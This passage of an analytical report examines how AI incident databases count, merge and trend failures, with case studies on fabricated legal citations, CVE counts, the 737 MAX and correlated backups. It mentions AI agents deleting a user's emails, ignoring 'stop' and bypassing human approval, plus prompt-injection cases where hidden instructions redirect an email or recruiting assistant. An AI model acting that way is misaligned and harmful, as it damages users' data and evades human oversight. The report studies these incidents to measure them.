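The researchers first joined records that shared an AIID identifier or an article's web address. A shared article is usually, but not always, good evidence that two records describe the same incident. For example, the AIID's main record of the Grok images and its record of the image of Renée Good share a Mother Jones article, so this rule would merge them unless it applies only to records from different databases.

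A language model then removed OECD records that described no actual harm or in which AI played no part. Next, a program clustered records that were dated within 45 days of each other and had a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.2. This low threshold puts many unrelated records together, but the language model, instructed to keep records apart when unsure, then divided each cluster into incidents.

The researchers took extra care with records from the AIID and AIAAIC by not letting the model merge any two of them while it was dividing clusters. Instead, the model compared two such records separately if their similarity was at least 0.3. If it judged them to be the same, it judged them twice more without seeing its first answer, and the researchers used the majority answer. The model followed the same procedure for groups that the program might have wrongly placed in different clusters.

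These repeated checks can prevent many wrong merges while losing few correct ones. Suppose the model wrongly answers "same" for 5 per cent of different pairs and correctly answers "same" for 90 per cent of matching ones. If its answers are independent, the checks reduce wrong merges to 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.5 per cent of different pairs, while correct merges fall only from 90 to 89.1 per cent of matching pairs. But the answers probably aren't independent, since whatever misled the model once may mislead it again. The checks also can't recover a missed merge, because nobody rechecks a pair that the model judged different.

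The 45-day limit fits poorly with the databases' dates. The AIID dates an incident by when it happened, whereas the OECD's monitor uses the date of the news report. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the date of the database record with the date the harm began, for incidents that had both, and found that the record's date was a median of 117 days later. Two databases could date the same event several months apart, so the program might never compare their records unless they shared an article or an identifier. The study's definition of an incident includes later lawsuits, which are even more likely to fall outside the limit.

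*Whose Risks Count?* apparently doesn't give the number of records before grouping or say how many incidents the databases shared. These figures can't be worked out from other studies. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* took 9,705 entries from the same databases and left duplicates in place, but subtracting 9,001 from 9,705 wouldn't give the number of duplicates, because the two studies collected their data at different times and only the later one screened out OECD records that didn't describe harm from AI.

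The researchers checked the labels that a language model gave each incident, such as the type of risk. On 100 incidents, the model agreed with a human coder at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They don't appear to have measured the accuracy of the grouping itself. If the grouping merged two separate events by mistake, the model and the human could still agree on the label for the combined incident, even though it never happened as described.

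### Measuring the mistakes

To measure how well a program merges reports, people first have to decide which reports describe the same failure. They can then calculate precision, which is the share of the pairs the program merged that match, and recall, which is the share of all matching pairs that the program merged.

Suppose ten reports describe five events. One event has four reports, another has three, and the other three events have one each. The group of four reports forms six pairs and the group of three forms three pairs, so nine pairs match.

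| What the program does | Pairs joined | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall | Events counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the two largest events | 21 | 9 | 43% | 100% | 4 |
| Splits the four reports into two pairs | 5 | 5 | 100% | 56% | 6 |
| Makes the same split and merges two of the single reports | 6 | 5 | 83% | 56% | 5 |

The last program counts the right number of events only because its two mistakes cancel out. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the groups are correct.

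High scores can also be misleading, because one large group can contain most of the matching pairs. The 112 posts about the deleted emails form 6,216 pairs, about 97 per cent of the matching pairs in the scheming study's final groups. If those groups are right, a program that merged only these posts would have perfect precision and 97 per cent recall, but it would count 784 incidents instead of 698. It is safer to also calculate the scores for each incident and average them.

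Recall is harder to measure than precision. A researcher can check every pair that the program joined, or a random sample of them, but missed matches are scattered among all the pairs that it left apart. In the scheming study, the program left more than 390,000 pairs apart. If someone checked 500 of those at random and found no missed matches, the full set could still contain more than 2,000. Checking the pairs that the program almost joined would probably find more missed matches for the same effort.

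People also need a definition of an incident before they can label the pairs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists two open questions: when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Two people who answer these differently will give the same program different scores.

None of the three large merging efforts seems to have published precision and recall for its merges. Shaffer Shane and colleagues made spot checks and adjusted their method several times as a result. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall for the method the OECD used before November 2024, but those scores measure how well the program identified AI incidents in the news, not how well it matched articles about the same incident.

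### What to do when in doubt

However good a program is, it will be unsure about some pairs. Let p be the probability that two reports describe the same event, W the cost of a wrong merge and M the cost of a missed one. Merging the reports has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and keeping them apart has an expected cost of pM. Merging is therefore better when

p > W / (W + M).

If a wrong merge is four times as bad as a missed one, the program should merge two reports only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that they match. This is the reasoning behind the instruction in *Whose Risks Count?* to keep doubtful records apart. For an engineer looking for signs of a recurring fault, missing a connection might instead be four times as bad as following up a false one, in which case any two reports with more than a 20 per cent chance of matching are worth linking. CVE also has different defaults for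 different kinds of doubt.

The harm from a wrong merge also depends on how easily someone can undo it. Unlike NASA, which destroys the original reports, *The Agent Incident Registry* keeps a list of which candidates went into each record and why, so anyone who disagrees with a merge can find and reverse it. Its software proposed links based on shared sources, identifiers, dates and similar titles. A person reviewed every link and merged 115 of the 602 candidates, leaving 487 records. Nobody could review 400,065 pairs this way, but a person could review the few hundred for which a program's output is least certain.

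People who need only a total can estimate it without deciding which doubtful records to merge. Suppose a database contains 100 separate pairs of records, each with a 30 per cent chance of describing one event. Keeping them all apart gives 200 events and merging them all gives 100, but the best estimate is 200 − (100 × 0.3) = 170. The database's maintainers can keep all 200 records and publish 170 as the estimated number of events. The estimate depends on the probabilities being accurate, so someone should check a sample of the pairs to see whether about three in ten match.

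## How counting rules change rates and trends

Measuring whether an AI system is becoming safer usually requires a base rate, which is the number of failures of a given kind divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which such a failure could have happened. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose 50 times in 10 million conversations, its base rate is 5 per million conversations. The rules for deciding which failures are the same change the failure count. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows the exposure.

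### From reports to a rate

Suppose a database receives 100 reports of the chatbot's dangerous advice in one year and 300 in the next. If each event produced two reports on average in the first year and four in the second, the number of events rose by only half, from 50 (100 ÷ 2) to 75 (300 ÷ 4), even though the number of reports tripled.

Duplicates distort a trend only if their share of reports changes. If each event had produced two reports in both years, the number of reports would have been double the number of events each time, and the tripling would have been real. The share often changes, because newspapers write more about a subject once the public takes an interest in it, and regulators change their reporting rules, as NHTSA did in 2025 when it stopped requiring most duplicate crash reports.

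Use of the chatbot may also have grown. If the chatbot had 10 million conversations in the first year and 20 million in the second, reported events fell from 5 to 3.75 per million conversations. If people reported one event in ten in the first year but one in five in the second, the actual number of events fell from 500 to 375.

| What someone measures | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
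| Reports | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Reported events | 50 | 75 | +50% |
| Reported events per million conversations | 5 | 3.75 | −25% |
| All events | 500 | 375 | −25% |
| All events per million conversations | 50 | 18.75 | −62.5% |

The whole table follows from one equation:

reports = exposure × events per use × share of events reported × reports per reported event

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that raw incident counts mix the first three of these factors. Merging duplicates corrects only the fourth. Even with every duplicate merged correctly, a database could show a 50 per cent rise in incidents for a chatbot whose failure rate had fallen by more than half.

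### Why a hundred failures may be worth only ten

Even an accurate count varies by chance from year to year. If failures happen independently and at a constant average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is the square root of the variance, so a count of 100 has a standard error of about 10.

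Failures that come from one flaw are not independent. Once the chatbot's maker installs a faulty update, patients keep getting the same bad advice until somebody removes the update. Suppose every faulty update causes exactly ten failures, and faulty updates arrive at random, ten a year on average.

1. The number of faulty updates, N, has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, so its variance is also 10.
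2. The number of failures is 10N, so its mean is 100.
3. Multiplying a quantity by 10 multiplies its variance by 10², so the variance of the number of failures is 100 × 10 = 1,000.
4. The standard error is √1,000 ≈ 32.

The year's 100 failures are only as informative about the underlying rate as ten independent events would be.

Real clusters differ in size, which adds more uncertainty. Let λ be the expected number of clusters and X the size of a cluster, with mean E[X]. Variation in the sizes contributes λ × Var(X) to the variance of the total. Variation in the number of clusters contributes λ × (E[X])², because each extra cluster adds E[X] failures on average. The sum is the variance of what statisticians call a compound Poisson distribution:

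Var(total) = λ × Var(X) + λ × (E[X])² = λ × E[X²]

If half of the faulty updates cause one failure and half cause 19, the average is still ten, but E[X²] is (1 + 361) ÷ 2 = 181, so the variance is 1,810 and the standard error is about 43. Large clusters contribute most of the variance because the formula squares their sizes.

An apparent trend can disappear once clustering is taken into account. Suppose failures rise from 100 to 140. If the failures are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(100 + 140) ≈ 15, and chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 40. If they come in clusters of ten, the standard error is √(1,000 + 1,400) ≈ 49, and chance could easily produce the same rise.

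The sum of the squared cluster sizes estimates the variance of the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with 895 posts on X, of which 112 were about one agent that deleted a user's emails. Those 112 posts add 12,544 to the sum. Adding the squares of the other groups they describe, and treating the remaining duplicates as pairs, brings it to about 13,700. The number of posts therefore has a standard error of about 117, compared with 30 from the simple formula, and the deleted-emails story accounts for nearly all of the difference.

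Merging posts into incidents removes that problem, but not the one in the chatbot example, where the ten failures were separate events involving different patients. Fixing that one requires knowing which events share a flaw. None of this matters to a health authority that only wants to know how many patients received bad advice last year. The answer is 100, and the standard error concerns what that number implies about other years.

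### Counting fabricated citations

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed court documents that cite cases invented by AI. Several people count these failures, so we can compare their counting rules on real data.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which two lawyers relied on ChatGPT for research. They cited at least six court decisions that do not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its entry for the case lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. One judge's decision therefore covers two lawyers and 18 errors.

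Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, counts court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on material invented by AI, though his database also includes some unconfirmed cases as a matter of judgement. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 in late November 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, provides a more detailed breakdown based on a copy of the database it downloaded on 12 October.

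| What someone counts | Number in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decisions worldwide | 2,184 |
| US decisions | 1,492 |
| US decisions that involve a lawyer | 587 |
| US decisions that involve a lawyer and a professional sanction | 116 |
| Law firms in those 587 decisions | About 660, as a rough estimate |
| Defective filings | Unknown |
| Mechanisms | One, or about four if each type of error counts separately |

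Vaquill gives the hypothetical example of a managing partner who tells colleagues that the database shows 2,184 sanctions against lawyers. That would be badly wrong, since many entries record only a warning, and most of the American ones concern people without a lawyer. In February 2026, a US appeals court cited Charlotin's much smaller figure of 239 cases involving American lawyers, which eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) treated as almost too low to believe.

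The number of defective filings is unknown because one decision can cover several. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a Kansas judge fined five lawyers over more than one brief. One dispute can also lead to several decisions, as *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* did with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. Many other defective filings must have escaped notice. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that we see only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

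There is no published count of individual lawyers either, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases that involved lawyers and counted 129 firms. If the same ratio holds for the 587 decisions, they involve about 660 firms, counting a firm again each time it appears. Half of the firms in the Stanford sample were solo practices, each with one lawyer. The number of individual lawyers could be higher than 660 because larger firms may have had several lawyers on a case, or lower because a lawyer who was caught twice would count only once.

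Counted by mechanism, nearly all of these failures may be the same one, in which a language model writes a plausible citation and nobody looks it up. The errors come in several types, and the legal research service Lexis plans to label four of them, including an invented case and an invented quotation from a real case. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* argues that such types matter because each requires a different method of checking. Counting by AI system is mostly impossible because the database names a tool for only 117 of the 587 decisions.

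Atherton and McGregor tell the AI Incident Database's editors to treat the defective filing as the event and to use the filing date. A draft corrected before filing normally doesn't count. One record on the database's *Legal integrity* page fits this rule. It covers a single brief, with nearly 30 defective citations, by two lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell, and has 26 reports attached. But the database's *Incident 1576* (2026) covers all the briefs in the *Lexos* case, so a record doesn't always stand for one filing.

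The database has a page for incidents involving AI-assisted legal research systems, but apparently no total for fabricated citations. Any such total must be much lower than Charlotin's, because the database's incident numbers cover every kind of harm from AI and had reached only 1618 by the end of its roundup for May to July 2026.

The OECD's monitor merges far more cases. Its record *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) covers lawyers in California, New Jersey and elsewhere. Another, *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025), draws on general articles about the problem. Counting these two records as two defective filings would give a very inaccurate total.

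Even people who count nearly the same thing get different totals. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US decisions, Lexis had 889 with a warning about unverifiable citations, and Westlaw had 797. UNC Law Library splits these figures by type of court. The federal counts are fairly close, from 645 to about 720, while the state counts run from 152 to about 340. The totals therefore differ proportionally more for state courts, perhaps because the commercial services collect fewer of their minor orders. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached its hundredth case in October 2026 by counting suspected cases along with confirmed ones.

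### Are fabricated citations becoming rarer?

Charlotin's case counts for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. According to Robert, Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The 2026 cases add up to 1,390, which leaves only 944 for all earlier years. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that cases have fallen all year or that 2026 has had more cases than all previous years combined.

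The recent quarters are probably incomplete. By the November figures, about 2,217 of the cases date from before October, but on 10 October the database listed only 2,184 cases in total, so Charlotin must have found some older decisions later. The same thing happened a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712 in December 2025, when Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day. Even six a day for the whole month would not bring that total to 944.

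Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. The *Lexos* lawyers filed their briefs in July 2025, and the judge sanctioned them in February 2026. If that delay is typical, the decisions from autumn 2026 mostly reflect how lawyers used AI that spring. Judges who have grown used to fabricated citations may also write about them less.

To find out whether AI-assisted filings have become more reliable, we would need to know how many there are. Princeton CITP cites a figure of 633,000 civil cases pending in the US federal courts in 2025. The ratio of the roughly 720 federal decisions in Charlotin's June count to these cases, about one per thousand, is not a failure rate for AI-assisted filings, because the decisions accumulated over three years, the cases are a snapshot, and nobody knows in how many of them anyone used AI. Charlotin may well be right about the decline, since better models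 should invent fewer cases. We would then expect fewer decisions, but a falling number is weak evidence by itself.

### When the reporters change

In February 2024, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became a CVE Numbering Authority, which let them assign CVE IDs to kernel flaws themselves. Until then, outsiders such as researchers and software companies had requested most of these IDs. The developers assign them much more broadly. They explain in their documentation that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that this is often not obvious when they fix it, so they call their approach "overly cautious".

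Linux kernel flaws had received a few hundred CVE IDs a year, but in 2024 they received more than 3,000, some of them for bugs that the developers had fixed years earlier. The CVE total for all software rose 38 per cent, from about 29,000 in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2024. Without the kernel, it would have risen by 29 per cent at most. The kernel didn't become ten times as dangerous in 2024, and anyone who used that year's CVE totals to compare Linux with a rival system would mostly have been comparing two policies for assigning IDs.

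A much larger surge followed in 2026. Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November. A change in CVE's rules can't explain this, because the counting rules are the same in the 2025 and 2026 editions. The number of organisations that assign IDs grew by only about a fifth between mid-2025 and August 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, which makes it much cheaper to look for flaws.

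Many of these flaws had presumably been in the software for years, so the total for 2026 reflects how hard people searched that year more than how carelessly programmers wrote code. If searchers run out of old flaws, the yearly total could fall even if new code is no better. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to count flaws by the year programmers introduced them and divide each count by the amount of code written that year.

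The rise still can't be dismissed as an artefact. According to Clubic, the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. At that rate, 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities would be exploited, compared with fewer than 700 of 2025's total. If the researchers measured the share the same way in both years, the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also roughly doubled.

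Smaller changes can distort a count in less visible ways. The UNC librarian who compared the three US totals had an automatic alert for new Westlaw cases about invented citations, but it stopped working when Westlaw reworded its warning. Anyone counting cases with the alert might have concluded that lawyers had stopped inventing citations.

Editors also affect totals when they decide where to look. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents it had missed. A chart of incidents by country would show a jump there because of the search. The AI Incident Database acknowledges that another group of incidents, in its May to July roundup, also partly reflects a deliberate search. These searches make the database better at showing what can go wrong, but they make it harder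 to compare one period with the next.

### Six hundred worker incidents or fifty-seven

On 1 August 2024, Theodore Ledford searched two databases for incidents that affected workers. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) reports 600 in the OECD's monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database. Ledford had to select the incidents differently in each database, so these counts don't show that the OECD's monitor catches ten times as many.

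| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | US incidents since January 2023 | All 721 incidents |
| How incidents qualified | Software had listed workers among those affected | Ledford searched for keywords, then chose by hand |
| Harms that had not happened | 35% of the results | Excluded |
| Result | 600 | 57 |

Removing the future threats from the OECD's results would leave about 390. In the other database, the keyword search alone found 126 incidents, more than half of which Ledford rejected on closer reading. Comparing 390 with 126 shrinks the difference from more than tenfold to about threefold, although neither database has changed. That comparison isn't fair either, because a keyword such as "compensation" also matches incidents about payments to consumers. Only 11 of the 33 incidents that matched "compensation" concerned labour.

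The two sets also differ in who counts as an affected worker. The OECD's label includes people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure to finish a product, while Ledford excluded disputes over the internal management of AI companies.

One possible explanation is that the OECD's software split stories that the AI Incident Database's editors kept together, but the figures don't clearly support this. The OECD's 600 incidents had 6,744 articles, or about 11 each, and the other database's 57 incidents had 533 reports, or about 9 each. But the OECD draws on far more news, so it could have split many stories and still have more articles per incident. The best test would be to count how many incidents each database made from the same set of articles. Ledford suggests comparing how the databases group news reports.

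The OECD changed its method a few months after Ledford's search, so the same query might give a different number today. Ledford doesn't use either total to estimate how many workers AI has harmed, and concludes that the two databases aren't detailed or reliable enough for planning worker protections.

### The 4.9-fold rise in scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 scheming-related incidents in the 32 days from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the 32 days to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold rise. They had merged posts about the same incident before counting, and they compared the rise with growth in general posting on X.

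The 112 posts about the deleted emails appeared within 17 days, apparently all in the final period. Without merging, each would have counted as a separate incident, bringing the final total to 430 and the rise to 6.6-fold.

Mistakes in merging are unlikely to explain the remaining rise. Wrong merges may have removed as many as 45 incidents, but even if all of them belonged to the first period, the count would still have risen 2.9-fold, from 110 to 319. To eliminate the rise, 254 of the final 319 incidents would have to be missed duplicates.

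Chance can't explain it either. Daily counts varied about 1.8 times as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, so some clustering probably remained after the merging. Even with a wider margin of error to allow for this, the range is roughly 3.4-fold to 7-fold.

Some of the rise in incidents could reflect people talking more about AI. Posts that a language model had flagged as possible reports of scheming grew 1.7-fold, and posts that reacted negatively to AI grew 1.3-fold. Incidents grew 4.9-fold, so incidents per flagged post rose nearly threefold. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the days between October and March, so that the result would not depend only on the first and last months. Estimated growth was about 47 per cent a month, or roughly 27 per cent after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post.

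Neither comparison measures how much people used AI agents, because someone can run an agent all day without posting about it, and many complaints about AI have nothing to do with agents. Several more capable models came out during these months, as did new tools for running agents, including OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agent that deleted the emails. Agent use could therefore have grown much faster than posts about AI. If it tripled, and users also became 1.5 times as likely to post a screenshot when an agent misbehaved, the result would be a 4.5-fold rise (3 × 1.5), and agents would have misbehaved at almost the same rate per use as before.

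Dividing by the number of posts also doesn't fully correct for changes in how people report. After a widely shared story about an agent that ignored instructions, other users may recognise the same behaviour and save proof of it. The share of flagged posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Either more scheming or better screenshots would produce that rise.

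The cut-off score also affects the count. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum score of 6 would have reduced the count to 182. It would be useful to check whether the number of these higher-scoring incidents grew as quickly as the rest, because counting them depends less on borderline judgements.

Many of the new incidents may also come from a few products. If one popular agent tends to ignore the word "stop", a hundred users can each have a separate incident caused by the same flaw. The rise would then be real, and important to those users, but it would be evidence about one agent, not AI systems in general.

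Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible explanations, and say that estimating how prone models are to scheming would require knowing the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. There is good evidence that X users documented several times as many incidents in March as in October, but it doesn't show whether a given agent had become more likely to scheme.

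### Annual totals without exposure

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses. They also note that a company's total can change when editors merge two entries for that company, even if nothing has changed outside the database. They advise researchers to record the date they accessed the data.

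The date of the count affects the annual totals in Stanford University's *AI Index Report*, which journalists and policymakers often cite. The 2024 edition, using the AI Incident Database, reported 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4 per cent, which implies that the 2023 total had by then grown to 149. Comparing the two published totals gives a rise of 89 per cent instead.

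The 56.4 per cent figure is better, but it still compares a newer year with an older one, for which editors had had more time to find incidents. The *Lexos* briefs, for example, date from July 2025 but did not appear in the database until July 2026, when the total for 2025 rose by one.

The 2023 edition of the *AI Index* used a different source, AIAAIC, and reported that AI incidents and controversies had increased 26-fold since 2012. Because that figure includes controversies, it can't be joined to the later figures to make a longer trend. People who repeat only the number omit the report's explanation that the growth reflected both greater use of AI and greater awareness of its misuse.

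An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, reports the share of media coverage that each of 14 themes receives instead of totals. This removes the effect of overall growth in news about AI, but a shrinking share can hide a growing problem. If incidents involving children rise from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share falls from 20% to 10% even though there are more of them.

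*A pragmatic classification framework* proposes estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and then comparing their growth. A problem is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use isn't falling, and "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use is steady or falling. The method can tolerate some bias, because a database that misses nine out of ten harms in both periods still gives the right trend. The framework recommends giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of a hundred, or when experts can't agree on a range.

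The framework's own example shows how much a trend depends on the unit counted, even before accounting for exposure. Its search for records about chatbots and self-harm found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But the two records from 2024 each concerned one person. Counting harms instead of records gives a rise of more than 5,000-fold, even at the software's lowest estimate for 2025.

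## Recognising a shared failure mechanism

A count can show that failures are becoming more common, but not whether they happen in the same way. Similar outcomes don't prove that they do, as the furniture shop's made-up rule for gift cards showed.

Suppose two delivery robots roll into canals. The first was following a map that still showed a demolished bridge, and the second's brakes failed on a wet slope. A third robot follows an outdated map towards another missing bridge, but a fence stops it. The first and third robots share a failure mechanism, reliance on an outdated map, although their outcomes differ.

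To show that two events share a mechanism, an investigator has to set out the causal steps in each and check that they match. Outdated maps in two robots don't establish a shared mechanism if one of the robots would have taken the same route with a new map. A useful check is whether the same kind of precaution, at the same step, would have prevented both events. A rule that robots must detect solid ground before moving onto it would have stopped the first robot and the third, but not the second. This check is looser than the fix test for flaws, since each robot's map may still need its own correction.

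### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off. Both aircraft had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Before each crash, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Another crew had the same problem in the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed.

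| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air, 29 October | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the sensor was wrong | Badly calibrated replacement | The same sensor | Disputed: electrical fault or bird strike |
| MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilots switched off the motor that MCAS used | Yes | No | Yes, but apparently switched it on again |
| Outcome | Safe landing | 189 people died | 157 people died |

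Sorting these flights by outcome would have missed the first one. The two crashes might have been classed as different failures if the original faults had to match, because the sensors probably went wrong for different reasons. The steps that matter begin with the false reading, because MCAS would act on it whatever its cause. Both crashes also involved the same flaw, since every 737 MAX had the same software.

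Boeing and the FAA understood much of this within ten days of the first crash. Boeing warned airlines about false sensor readings on 6 November, and the next day the FAA ordered them to update their flight manuals with instructions for switching off the motor. This left pilots to interrupt the chain. The Ethiopian pilots apparently switched off the motor, but then couldn't adjust the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

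The FAA took three days after the second crash to act on the connection. On 12 March it said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but the next day it grounded them, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that showed similar flight paths. The similar flight paths were a good reason for a precaution, but they couldn't show why the aircraft had dived. The flight recorder data could show this, and a preliminary report on 4 April described the false reading and the repeated nose-down movements.

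In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, which a congressional committee published a year later, the FAA predicted about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't correct MCAS. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the malfunction. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The estimate of fifteen crashes was probably far too low. The FAA expected the fleet to reach about 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019. If the estimate had been right, and each aircraft flew for 30 to 45 years at constant risk, the chance of another crash in the 132 days after the first would have been only about 1 to 1.5 per cent. Of the three flights known to have had the malfunction, two crashed. Crews who coped easily might never have reported it, so the true share of crashes could be lower, but the assumed 1 in 100 looks very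 optimistic. The FAA had recognised the mechanism in time but misjudged how often crews could stop it.

### A list of weakness types

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the closest thing software has to a public list of mechanisms. It catalogues the types of weakness behind the individual vulnerabilities in the CVE list. CWE describes weaknesses at four levels of detail, from broadest to narrowest: pillars, classes, bases and variants. (These variants are unrelated to the AI Incident Database's.) For example, "code injection" is a base, and one of its variants covers only programs that treat incoming text as code through a command such as "eval". A class usually specifies one or two aspects of a weakness, such as the behaviour and the resource involved, while a variant specifies three to five.

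CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection released in April 2026, contains 17 types of weakness. Thirteen also occur in ordinary software, and four are specific to AI.

| Weakness | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Software that recognises images or sounds can't cope with inputs that someone has altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | A product uses a model's output without checking it properly |
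| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that stops the model telling the developer's instructions from outside text |
| CWE-1434 | A model's settings make errors unacceptably frequent |

None of the four is specifically about how a developer trained the model. CWE has since added 16 more weaknesses, at least one of them about hardware.

One failure can involve several types of weakness. For example, an email assistant might obey a stranger's hidden instruction and forward the user's files because the prompt mixed instructions with outside text (CWE-1427), nothing checked the model's output (CWE-1426), and the assistant had more access than it needed (CWE-250). In CWE, a chain is a set of weaknesses that an attacker must reach one after another, and a composite is a set that must all be present at once. Two failures that share one type of weakness may therefore differ in all their other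 weaknesses.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, describes one example. A crafted prompt could make one of Amazon's tools for AI agents run code without the human approval it normally requires. Amazon fixed the flaw in a new version. The record lists it under CWE-1427, which also fits the recruiter's system that follows instructions hidden in an applicant's CV. Outside text steers a model in both cases, but only Amazon's tool had an approval step to bypass, so repairing that step does not help the recruiter score CVs.

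The AI types are also less settled than the older ones. CWE notes that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. "Prompt injection", for instance, refers to what an attacker does, and several different design mistakes can let it succeed. CWE also observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe weaknesses common in all kinds of software.

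CWE version 5.0, released in October 2026, may make comparisons easier. According to CWE's *News & Events* (2026), entries can now state which aspects distinguish two weaknesses, mark overlapping types, and give the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers add backups to protect people from failures they can't prevent. If each of two backups fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables both. In 2011, for example, a tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

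Let p be the chance that one backup fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. The chance that both fail is then approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If p is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.11 per cent, about eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. A third backup with the same shared cause would hardly help, because that cause would still disable all three 0.1 per cent of the time.

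MCAS did not compare readings from several sensors. Doing so protects an aircraft if one sensor fails by itself, but may not help if several fail together. On a Lufthansa flight in 2014, two of an Airbus's three angle sensors froze in similar positions, and its computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft dropped about 4,000 feet before the pilots recovered.

Copies of one AI model can fail together in the same way if one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a company gives the same question to two copies and accepts the answer only if they agree. The copies have identical weights but may choose their words partly at random. Let q be the chance that the model fails on a particular question. Two copies both fail on that question with a chance of q², so the average over all questions is

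E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

The variance term is the extra rate of joint failure that comes from sharing weights. Suppose the model fails on 1 per cent of questions on average. If every question is equally hard, the copies fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If the model always fails on 1 per cent of questions and never on the rest, the copies fail together 1 per cent of the time, so the second copy adds no protection. If it always fails on 0.1 per cent of questions and fails 0.9 per cent of the time on the others, they fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, as with the two backups.

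This calculation doesn't apply to copies that do unrelated jobs, because none of them is a backup for another. A shared flaw can still cause many failures among them, which makes counts less reliable, as clusters do. Copies that check each other may fail more independently if they receive different information. For example, a second copy that looks up a dose in a medical database could catch an error that it would repeat if it worked from memory.

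Using different models should help, but their failures may not be independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different people found the same parts of the problem hard. AI developers may have even more in common, since they train models on some of the same public text.

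### What the Agent Incident Registry records

The 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* describe failures and demonstrated vulnerabilities disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has fields for the part of the product involved, how the failure began, how independently the agent acted, what it could do, what followed and whether any safeguard worked. If a source doesn't provide a detail, the record marks it as unknown.

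The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data, but no customer is known to have lost any. The registry classes that case as a demonstration and Replit's deleted database as realised harm.

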